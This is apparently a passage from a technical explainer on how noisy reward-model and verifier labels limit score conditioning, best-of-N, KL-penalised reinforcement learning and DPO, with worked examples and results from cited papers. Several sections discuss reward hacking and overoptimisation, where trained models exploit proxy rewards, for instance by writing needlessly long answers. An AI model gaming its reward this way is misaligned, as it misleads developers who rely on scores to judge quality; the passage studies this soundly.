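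An example from Russo shows how sampling differs from voting. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the model's successes, so a model that imitates those successes and samples normally picks it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Greedy decoding would pick the better option every time and reach 50.5%.

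For mathematics, developers more often sample many full solutions and take the most common final answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right a third of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten numbers, each gets about 7% of the samples, and the most common answer is almost always the right one. But if most of its mistakes come from forgetting the same minus sign, they produce the same wrong answer, which almost always wins the vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives the same condition for low-temperature sampling, which works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A reward model that repeatedly accepts the same tempting mistake adds many correlated errors to the training data.

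Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out an extreme version of this effect for a simple classifier that chooses between two answers. Before training, a filter keeps a share φ of the correct examples and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong examples before filtering is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

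and gets everything wrong if the share is above it. This amounts to asking whether correct examples are in the majority after filtering. For the reward model in the example, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.2, so the threshold is 82%. The pool with 70% wrong answers passes and the pool with 90% fails, so a label precision of 66% would lead to perfect accuracy and one of 33% to none at all. The checker's threshold is 99%. Real problems have more than two possible answers and real datasets are finite, so nobody should expect such a sharp jump.

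Further rounds of training can also help, but the gain is limited because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score. After one round, a perfect imitator writes only responses that the reward model already labels "high", so labelling them again removes nothing and accuracy stays at 66%. If the reward model's mistakes were instead independent in each round, a second round would multiply the odds by 4.5 again and raise accuracy to 90%. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a theoretical study of repeated rounds with a verifier, finds that the results depend on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

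### Requesting a graded attribute

Attributes such as helpfulness come in degrees, so precision is no longer the natural measure. The correlation between the predicted and true attribute takes its place. Let *S* be the predicted score and *T* the true level, both in standard deviations from their averages. If they are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relationship) and have correlation ρ, then

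$$T = \rho S + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\; E$$

where *E* is random noise that has nothing to do with *S* and averages zero. A perfect imitator asked for *S* = 2 writes responses with that predicted score, and their true level averages 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.7, a request for 2 standard deviations above average yields 1.4. Individual responses still vary around this figure, with a standard deviation of about 0.71.

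Gao and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score raises the true reward by less than the score. They call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, the true reward rises only half as much as the score. The correlation between the two is then 0.71, not 0.5, because the noise also makes the standard deviation of the score larger than that of the true reward.

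Errors in a score are often more systematic than this. Suppose a helpfulness score is 0.6 times true helpfulness plus 0.6 times length plus 0.53 times random noise, all measured in standard deviations, and that helpfulness and length are unrelated. If a user requests a helpfulness score of 2, the responses will average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in both helpfulness and length. If responses usually average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, the new ones will average nearly 300. If the errors were purely random and the score's correlation with true helpfulness were still 0.6, helpfulness would rise just as much but length would stay the same. A developer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone what else a request will change.

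SteerLM partly fixes this by letting users request verbosity separately. In this example, requesting a helpfulness score of 2 and average length would raise true helpfulness by 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.2, because with length held at average, more of the score has to come from being helpful. But responses with that combination are rare in the training data, and the approach works only for side effects that the developer has thought to label.

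### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't imitate a labelled set, but label errors limit it in a similar way. The exact solution given earlier multiplies the original model's probability for each response by the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true reward is the covariance between the true reward and this weight, measured on the original model's responses:

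$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r^*, w\big)$$

The trained model's average true reward is 𝔼[*w r\**]. Because the weights average 1, the original model's average true reward is 𝔼[*w*]𝔼[*r\**]. The gain from training is the difference between the two, which is by definition the covariance of *w* and *r\**. Training therefore helps to the extent that it gives more weight to responses with higher true reward.

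The same 1,000 answers now get a reward of 1 if labelled "high" and 0 otherwise, with β = 0.5. The reward model's labels give each accepted answer a weight of 2.04 and each rejected answer 0.28, which raises accuracy from 30% to 56%. The checker's labels raise it to 73%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, accuracy reaches 66% and 97%, respectively. These figures match the label precisions given earlier, and lowering β further doesn't help because all accepted answers get the same reward, whether they are correct or wrong.

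The identity needs only samples from the original model, so a developer can also use it to estimate the gain before any training. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the estimate typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. They suggest scoring the same samples with several candidate reward models and with a trusted measure of quality, then choosing the reward model with the largest predicted gain. The estimate assumes ideal training, so a real run may gain less.

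They also derive a result for imperfect rewards. The error in the proxy reward, *n*, is the proxy score minus the true reward. Compared with training on the true reward, training on the proxy multiplies each response's weight by a factor proportional to *e*^(*n*/β). If the reward model scores one response a point too high, that response's weight relative to an accurately scored one grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 55 when β is 0.25. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so a developer who does this to get more out of a reward model also increases the effect of its errors. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect, because it cancels when the weights are scaled to average 1.

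Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the ones they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models grows, the result approaches what training on their average output would give. If all the models are biased towards long answers, their average is too. Developers often build these models from the same base model, which makes shared errors likely.

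### The Gaussian case

If the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, the limit has a simple formula. Across the original model's responses, let σ be the true reward's standard deviation, *s* the proxy's standard deviation, and ρ the correlation between the two rewards.

1. Multiplying a Gaussian's probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β) moves its average up by *s*²/β and leaves its spread unchanged.
2. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread is the squared distance between their averages divided by 2*s*². Here that is *s*²/(2β²), so *s*/β = √(2KL).
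3. The true reward moves by its covariance with the proxy divided by β, which is ρσ*s*/β.

Putting the last two together gives

$$\text{true gain} = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point on a 10-point scale, and training moves the model by a KL divergence of 2. A perfect reward would raise quality by 2 points, and a reward model with a correlation of 0.6 with quality would raise it by 1.2. Reaching 2 points with that reward model would take a KL divergence of about 5.6, nearly three times as much. The proxy score rises by √(2KL) of its own standard deviations whatever the correlation is, so someone who watched only the score could not tell the two training runs apart.

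The formula also roughly predicts the gain from best-of-*N* selection. With 16 samples, the KL divergence is about 1.8, so the formula gives 1.9ρσ. The actual gain is slightly less, 1.77ρσ, because the highest of 16 random draws from a Gaussian is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

### When more training lowers the true reward

In the Gaussian case with a positive correlation, more optimisation always helps, even if the gain per unit of KL divergence keeps shrinking. In experiments, however, Gao and colleagues saw the score from their stand-in for the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation continued, which they called overoptimisation.

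A toy example shows how this can happen with a score that looks very good at the start. Suppose the score is simply the length of a response, *L*, in standard deviations from average. Suppose also that the true reward is *L* − *L*²/4, so longer responses are better up to a point and then get worse. Among the original model's responses, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.94. Training with a KL penalty moves the average length up by √(2KL), and the gain in true reward works out as

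$$\text{true gain} = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}$$

The gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 2. It falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 8, and beyond that the model is worse than before training. The high correlation held for responses of ordinary length, but training moved the model away from them.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results, using *d* = √KL to measure distance. The stand-in's score followed *d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-*N* and *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning, with *a* and *b* fitted to the data. The toy example has the same form as the best-of-*N* curve, with *a* = √2 and *b* = 1/2. In both formulas, *a* describes the initial rise in the stand-in's score, and *b* describes the later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial rise and the rise in the proxy's score to noise. They attribute the later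 fall mostly to responses unlike the ones the proxy had trained on. They also mention that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their curves fell later. More training comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A KL penalty affected the stand-in's score much as stopping training early did, though Gao and colleagues say this result may depend on their training settings.

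Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so these models evidently learn to overdo other things besides length.

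More preference data allows further optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log *M*, KL), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If only the data limits the gain, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 41%. The formula also implies that the sensible amount of KL divergence grows with log *M*. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak reward closely fitted √(log *M*), with an *R*² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. Plain log *M* reached 0.990, so the results support slow growth much more clearly than they support the square root.

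Rare but enormous errors cause a different kind of failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are uncommon but far more common than in a Gaussian. Suppose a model writes a particular useless response once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by a million points. Raising its frequency to once in 1,000 adds nearly 1,000 points to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.004, so the KL penalty barely changes, and the other 999 responses needn't improve.

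A similar result can be proved for selecting responses whose score is above a threshold, which is close to conditioning on a very high score. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back down to where it started, because extreme scores nearly always come from large errors. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, average quality keeps rising with the threshold, provided that quality has no upper limit.

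Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores turned up very little. This makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for ordinary overoptimisation, at least in models like these. A bounded reward, such as a 0-to-4 rating or a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out extreme scores. But Kwa and colleagues also think that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and the length example shows that dependent errors can do a lot of damage without any extreme values.

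A developer who knows only the correlation *r* between the proxy and true rewards can still get a weak guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves that the true gain is at least *r* times the proxy reward, minus a penalty. The penalty has a factor of √(1 − *r*²) and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. At the toy example's correlation of 0.94, this factor is still 0.33, so the guaranteed gain can fall to zero if the model moves far enough.

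### Accuracy and the speed of training

The precision and covariance results describe a perfectly trained model. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, and in that case the most accurate reward isn't always the best one to train on.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reward variance, which is how much scores differ between the responses a model is likely to write, matters too. Suppose two reward models rank every pair of responses identically, but one scores a pair 0.50 and 0.51 while the other scores it 0 and 1. If the ranking is right, both have perfect accuracy, but the first gives training a very weak signal. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the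 bound.

The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels, each with a different mix of responses from Pythia and from other models. They also made a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but with scores closer together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

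| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five proxy reward models | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 0.26 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 100% | 0.11 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even though its rankings were perfect. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies than under ArmoRM, and in some cases it fell.

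After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative figure is weak evidence that accuracy hurts, because the correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow. Razin and colleagues also note that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. In another experiment, with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

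The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one language model's typical responses may give nearly equal scores to another's, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for every language model.

Verifiers have the same problem on hard prompts. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. If it accepts none, the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In the pool with 100 correct answers, the variance is 0.09 with the verifier and 0.20 with the reward model. The model could therefore improve faster at first with the reward model, even though two-thirds of the answers the reward model accepts are wrong. None of this applies to best-of-*N* selection, because only the ranking matters there and a perfectly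 accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Preference optimisation with noisy labels

DPO learns from pairs of responses, so a label error means the worse response is labelled "chosen". In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse what happens when the two labels are swapped at random in a share ε of the pairs. Their theory covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of data.

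They model the prompts as two clusters in the language model's internal representation, with opposite preferences. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2 + \gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

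where *N* is the number of training examples and *O*(·) hides a constant. With enough data, the method can therefore tolerate any random error rate below 50%. This works because the correct labels outnumber the swapped ones within each cluster, and training learns which side is in the majority. A score-conditioned model that samples normally would reproduce the minority as well.

The required amount of data grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of swapped labels. Training with 40% swapped labels instead of 10% therefore takes about 16 times as many examples, and even more if the clusters are loosely concentrated. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so the model ranks new pairs no better than chance.

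Im and Li tested how label errors affect accuracy by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that can't communicate. The model's representations separated the preferred and rejected answers more clearly for the second set, and accuracy on that set held up at higher error rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated both sets more clearly, was also more robust to label errors. One model may therefore be able to learn from a dataset that is too noisy for another.

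Reward models can also learn from noisy comparisons. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated its experiments with random label noise, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the peak reward still grew slowly and steadily with the number of comparisons. The theory behind the experiment predicts the same growth pattern with or without noise, but noise can reduce the gain at any given number of comparisons.

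Both results depend on the errors being random. A labeller that favours long answers mislabels pairs in which the better response is much shorter, so most of the labels for those pairs may be wrong. Collecting more labels from it only reinforces the model's bias toward length. Im and Li also measure how well a model ranks pairs, and a model can rank two given responses correctly without being able to write the better one.

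## Score conditioning and preference optimisation on the same labels

Once a labeller has marked answers "high" or "low", a developer can write each mark into the prompt and fine-tune, or pair "high" answers with "low" ones and run DPO. Im and Li's results suggest that random label errors may harm DPO less than fine-tuning on marked prompts, because DPO can learn the pattern that most of the labels follow. A fair test has to vary the training objective and the source of the labels separately.

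| | Labels from a reward model | Labels from a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score conditioning | An answer with its predicted score in the prompt | An answer with "passed" or "failed" in the prompt |
| Preference optimisation | The answer with the higher predicted score, chosen over one with a lower score | An answer that matches the key, chosen over one that doesn't |

Comparing two cells in the same column shows the effect of the objective, and comparing two cells in the same row shows the effect of the labels. Many published comparisons change both at once. For example, if DPO on verifier-checked pairs beats SteerLM on predicted scores, the difference could come from either the objective or the labels.

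Even plain DPO often relies on a model's labels. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the scores came from GPT-4.

Some studies hold either the objective or the data fixed. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) keeps DPO and the starting model and changes only the labels, which come either from a set of explicit rules or from a language-model judge. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) keeps the data and changes the objective. It trains DeepSeek-R1-8B to help people reframe how they explain events, either by fine-tuning on the chosen responses or by running DPO on the pairs. Fine-tuning raised the score for healthier coping from 3.51 to 3.66 but lowered coherence from 4.73 to 4.54. DPO raised the coping score to 4.21 and coherence slightly. However, fine-tuning did not use the rejected responses, so DPO had more information as well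 as a different objective. Score conditioning would have been a fairer comparison, since it uses both chosen and rejected responses.

The two objectives also overlap. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general loss that compares how much training has shifted the probabilities of two or more responses with how much their rewards differ. The paper shows that DPO and SteerLM 2.0 are both special cases of this loss, even though SteerLM 2.0 includes requested scores in its prompt.

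### What pairs can add

In the example with 1,000 answers, the reward model labels 410 answers "high", of which 270 are correct, and 590 "low", of which 30 are correct. The table shows what happens if a developer pairs "high" and "low" answers at random, with the checker's labels for comparison.

| "High" answer | "Low" answer | Share of pairs, reward model | Share of pairs, checker |
|---|---|---|---|
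| Correct | Wrong | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Correct | Correct | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 32.4% | 2.4% |

When the reward model labels the answers, about 36% of the pairs are ties, in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. In 97% of the pairs that differ in correctness, the correct answer is the preferred one. Reversed pairs are rare because each requires two labelling mistakes, a wrong answer labelled "high" and a correct one labelled "low".

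The 97% doesn't depend on how hard the problems are. The ratio of correctly ordered pairs to reversed ones is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 36$$

where 0.9 and 0.2 are the rates at which the reward model accepts correct and wrong answers, and 0.1 and 0.8 are the rates at which it rejects them. The share of correct answers cancels out. In the hardest pool, with only 10 correct answers, label precision drops to 4% but 97% of the pairs that differ still point the right way. The trouble is that only 4.5% of the pairs differ, so nearly all of the training data is ties.

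This calculation assumes that the reward model's errors on the two answers are independent once we know which answers are correct, and that its error rates are the same for every problem. This assumption is most likely to fail when comparing answers to the same problem, as DPO does. Suppose the reward model accepts a tempting mistake 90% of the time and the correct solution only 20% of the time. The ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs then falls to 1 to 36, so nearly all of the informative pairs for that problem train the model to prefer the mistake.

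Preference pairs help when the model learns general features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Correct answers make up 66% of the chosen side and only 5% of the rejected side, so sound reasoning is a good clue to which answer won. A model that memorised every label would instead give all its probability to "high" answers. If it kept their original proportions, it would still be right 66% of the time, so DPO does not necessarily turn 66% accuracy into 97%.

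DPO also uses preference pairs to directly lower the probability of a bad response under the same prompt that users will later send. In score conditioning, a wrong answer labelled "low" becomes less likely under the "high" label only as other answers become more likely.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a case where the choice of training method made a large difference. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics solutions from two weaker models, s1-7B and s1-3B. They treated all s1-7B solutions as chosen and all s1-3B solutions as rejected, without checking any answers. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1 solutions that a verifier had sorted into correct and incorrect. Fine-tuning copies the chosen solutions, so their quality matters. DPO can improve a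 model even when both solutions are mediocre, if the chosen one differs from the rejected one in a useful way.

A follow-up experiment shows that the labels sometimes matter little. Lee and colleagues paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems in every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Every combination improved on the starting model's score of about 71.1% on mathematics, even deliberately reversed pairs, in which the chosen answer was incorrect and the rejected one correct. Pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs with two incorrect answers gave the worst, 71.9%.

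Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. That doesn't easily explain the results with reversed pairs, unless the incorrect solutions were often better reasoned. Some of the improvement may instead have come from something all four datasets shared, such as practice on similar problems. Either way, the number of correctly ordered pairs poorly predicts the size of the gain when the starting model is already good at the task.

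### Errors shared by every response to a prompt

A reward model may score all responses to some prompts too high or too low. Its score can be written as

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + c(x) + e(x, y)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the error common to all responses to prompt *x*, and *e*(*x*, *y*) is the error specific to one response. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes *c*(*x*).

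Suppose a reward model scores every answer about tax law one point too high, so two answers that deserve 3 and 2 get 4 and 3. The error cancels when the two are compared, so DPO still receives the right label. A score-conditioned model, however, learns to associate a score of 4 with tax law answers that deserve 3. A bias towards long answers doesn't cancel in this way, because the two answers usually differ in length.

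Score conditioning needs a score of 4 to mean the same thing on every prompt. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model may not meet this requirement, because they contain an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues point out in HelpSteer2 that a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. In their later HelpSteer2-Preference paper, the best Bradley–Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, while regression models usually stayed between 0 and 4. They therefore recommend regression models for filtering fine-tuning data by an absolute threshold, and the same reasoning applies to score conditioning.

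Sun and colleagues' loss cancels an error shared by any number of responses to a prompt, not just two. Some reinforcement-learning methods do so too, by subtracting the average score of other responses to the same prompt. A developer could do something similar for score conditioning by labelling each response relative to others for its prompt, but the user could then no longer request a fixed level of quality.

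### Fresh samples

DPO can use pairs sampled from the model being trained, so the pairs include the model's current mistakes. If the model often drops a minus sign, some samples will contain that error, and a good labeller will reject them. A fixed dataset written by other models may contain no examples of that error.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement-learning methods in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, and recommend training on the model's own imperfect responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reviews findings that DPO on fixed data can settle on biased solutions that exploit responses unlike those it was trained on, and that repeating DPO with new samples may help. It also reviews findings that well-tuned PPO, which always uses new samples, consistently beat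 DPO on benchmarks.

Score conditioning can also use new samples, as Quark and SteerLM 2.0 do. Comparing DPO on new samples with plain SteerLM on old ones therefore changes both the data and the objective.

### What pairs lose

Comparing responses to the same prompt discards information about how good each one is. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems this causes.

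DPO can make a model unlearn good answers. If response A scores 9 out of 10 and response B scores 8, DPO raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, though B is nearly as good. In Sun and colleagues' framework, DPO corresponds to an infinite target gap between the two responses, whatever their actual scores. It therefore keeps pushing them apart until something else, such as the end of training, stops it.

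DPO can also reinforce poor answers. Suppose three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset pairs each of the first two with the third. Both the 9 and the 1 are then "chosen", and no pair trains the model to prefer the 9 to the 1.

Zhang and colleagues fix this by combining DPO with score conditioning. They define a new reward that depends on a target score *g*:

$$R(x, y, g) = -\big(g - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

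The best response is now the one whose score is closest to the target. They then use each original pair twice, with a different target each time. For responses A and B above, the calculation goes like this:

| Target in the prompt | Reward for A (score 9) | Reward for B (score 8) | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | A | B |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | B | A |

The model then trains with ordinary DPO on both versions. It learns to avoid B when the requested score is 9 but to write B when the requested score is 8, so it does not unlearn a good answer. A chosen response that scored only 1 is used as an example of that score. At run time, the requested score is 10, even if few training responses scored that high.

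The main experiments used GPT-4 scores from UltraFeedback. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a language model judges the responses, and the AlpacaEval figures here are corrected for length.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before DPO | Plain DPO | With target scores | With target scores, half the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 | 26.9 |
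| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 41.3 |

Using every pair twice doubles the dataset, so the last column shows results with half the prompts, which makes the dataset the same size as for plain DPO. The model still does better than with plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues also checked for unlearning directly. On test prompts, plain DPO substantially lowered the probability of rejected responses that had scored above 5, and training with target scores lowered it much less.

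The gains are much smaller on questions with known answers. Across six academic benchmarks, target scores raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points over plain DPO for four of the five models and lowered it by 0.3 for Mistral-7B. Much of the large improvement on AlpacaEval may therefore reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 both judged the responses and provided the labels.

Unlearning may not be the main problem, either. Reward-aware preference optimisation, which Sun and colleagues generalise, replaces DPO's infinite target gap with the actual difference in scores, so it should stop pushing down responses that are nearly as good as the preferred ones. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, it scored 20.3 on AlpacaEval for Qwen and 43.1 for Gemma, both below plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, so better tuning might change this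 result.

Another of their experiments varies both the labels and the objective, which few papers do. They sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and picked the best and worst with one of two reward models: PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, or ArmoRM, which has 8 billion and is much more accurate. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores; the model scored 22.9 before training. The method in the right-hand column uses only the chosen response's score as a target, to keep the datasets the same size.

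| Labels | Plain DPO | DPO with the chosen response's score as target |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 41.8 | 44.7 |
| ArmoRM | 42.3 | 48.7 |

Switching to the better reward model added only 0.6 points to plain DPO, but 4.0 points when the prompt contained the score. This makes sense if plain DPO depends only on the order of the best and worst responses, which even a weak reward model often gets right. Conditioning on a score also depends on the score being right. With PairRM, using both responses as targets raised the result to 48.2, which suggests that the second copy of each pair compensates for some label errors. Without the length correction, the better reward model still favoured the score-conditioned version, but it raised that version's result by only 0.7 points and lowered plain DPO's by 3.0.

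Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with SteerLM on the UltraFeedback data, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. Their method had a higher AlpacaEval win rate across different verbosity settings. Both methods put scores in the prompt, so the result favours adding pairs to score conditioning but doesn't show that plain DPO would have beaten SteerLM.

### Nvidia's comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and both versions of SteerLM when they released HelpSteer2 in 2024. The models are now old, but the design is still informative. All the methods used Llama 3 70B. People rated the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2 on the five attributes described earlier, and a reward model trained on those ratings provided more labels.

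- For DPO, the team made 7,221 pairs from the human helpfulness ratings. In a further stage, iterative DPO, they sampled ten responses for each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst by a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence.
- PPO used the same weighted sum as its reward, on HelpSteer2's prompts.
- For SteerLM, the reward model scored the responses in Daring Anteater, a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations.
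- SteerLM 2.0 started from that model and ran two rounds, each with ten samples for 20,000 prompts. It requested the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without scores | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on human labels | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.7 | 41.8 |
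| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 are the closest match, because both used the same reward model and ten samples for each of 20,000 prompts from the same dataset. SteerLM 2.0 did better on MT-Bench, which has prompts with several requirements and follow-up questions. DPO did better on Arena-Hard and on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. They were about equal on AlpacaEval. The match isn't perfect, since DPO also had an earlier stage with human labels, and SteerLM 2.0 learned from all ten samples for each prompt, while DPO learned from only two.

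SteerLM 2.0's 0.19-point lead on MT-Bench is also weak evidence in its favour. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. When Sun and colleagues later compared two training datasets over three runs each, the reward they were optimising differed clearly between the datasets, but MT-Bench scores varied too much to show a difference.

The labels plausibly explain DPO's advantage on TruthfulQA. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so choosing the more helpful response usually means choosing the more correct one. However, SteerLM's labels came from the same ratings and didn't produce the same gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's score dropped because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions to keep the model good at them.

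Scores in the prompt helped most when the training responses varied in quality. If nearly all responses are good, their scores differ little, so the model can learn little from them. SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 when trained on Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 when trained on Daring Anteater, whose responses mostly came from a strong model.

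In HelpSteer2-Preference, also from 2024, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. All three started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. DPO trained directly on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, while the other two used a reward model trained on those pairs to score new responses.

| Training | Labels | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
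|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | Human preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | Reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | Reward model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE produced responses almost 50% longer than DPO's, but still scored 17 points higher on AlpacaEval after the length correction. Two DPO variants that used the strength of each preference as well as its direction scored about the same as plain DPO.

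DPO trained directly on human labels and performed worst of the three. This suggests that reward-model errors were not the main limit, since the reward model learned from the same human judgements and can only have added errors. The reward model's advantage is that it can label responses people never saw, including those the model produces during training. But this comparison, too, changes the objective along with the label source, so it can't separate their effects.

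PPO and REINFORCE used the same prompts and reward model, but their Arena-Hard scores differed by 26 points, a bigger difference than replacing human labels with a reward model's made. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how each algorithm estimates whether a response was better than expected. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward, which can be biased or unstable. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses per prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other three.

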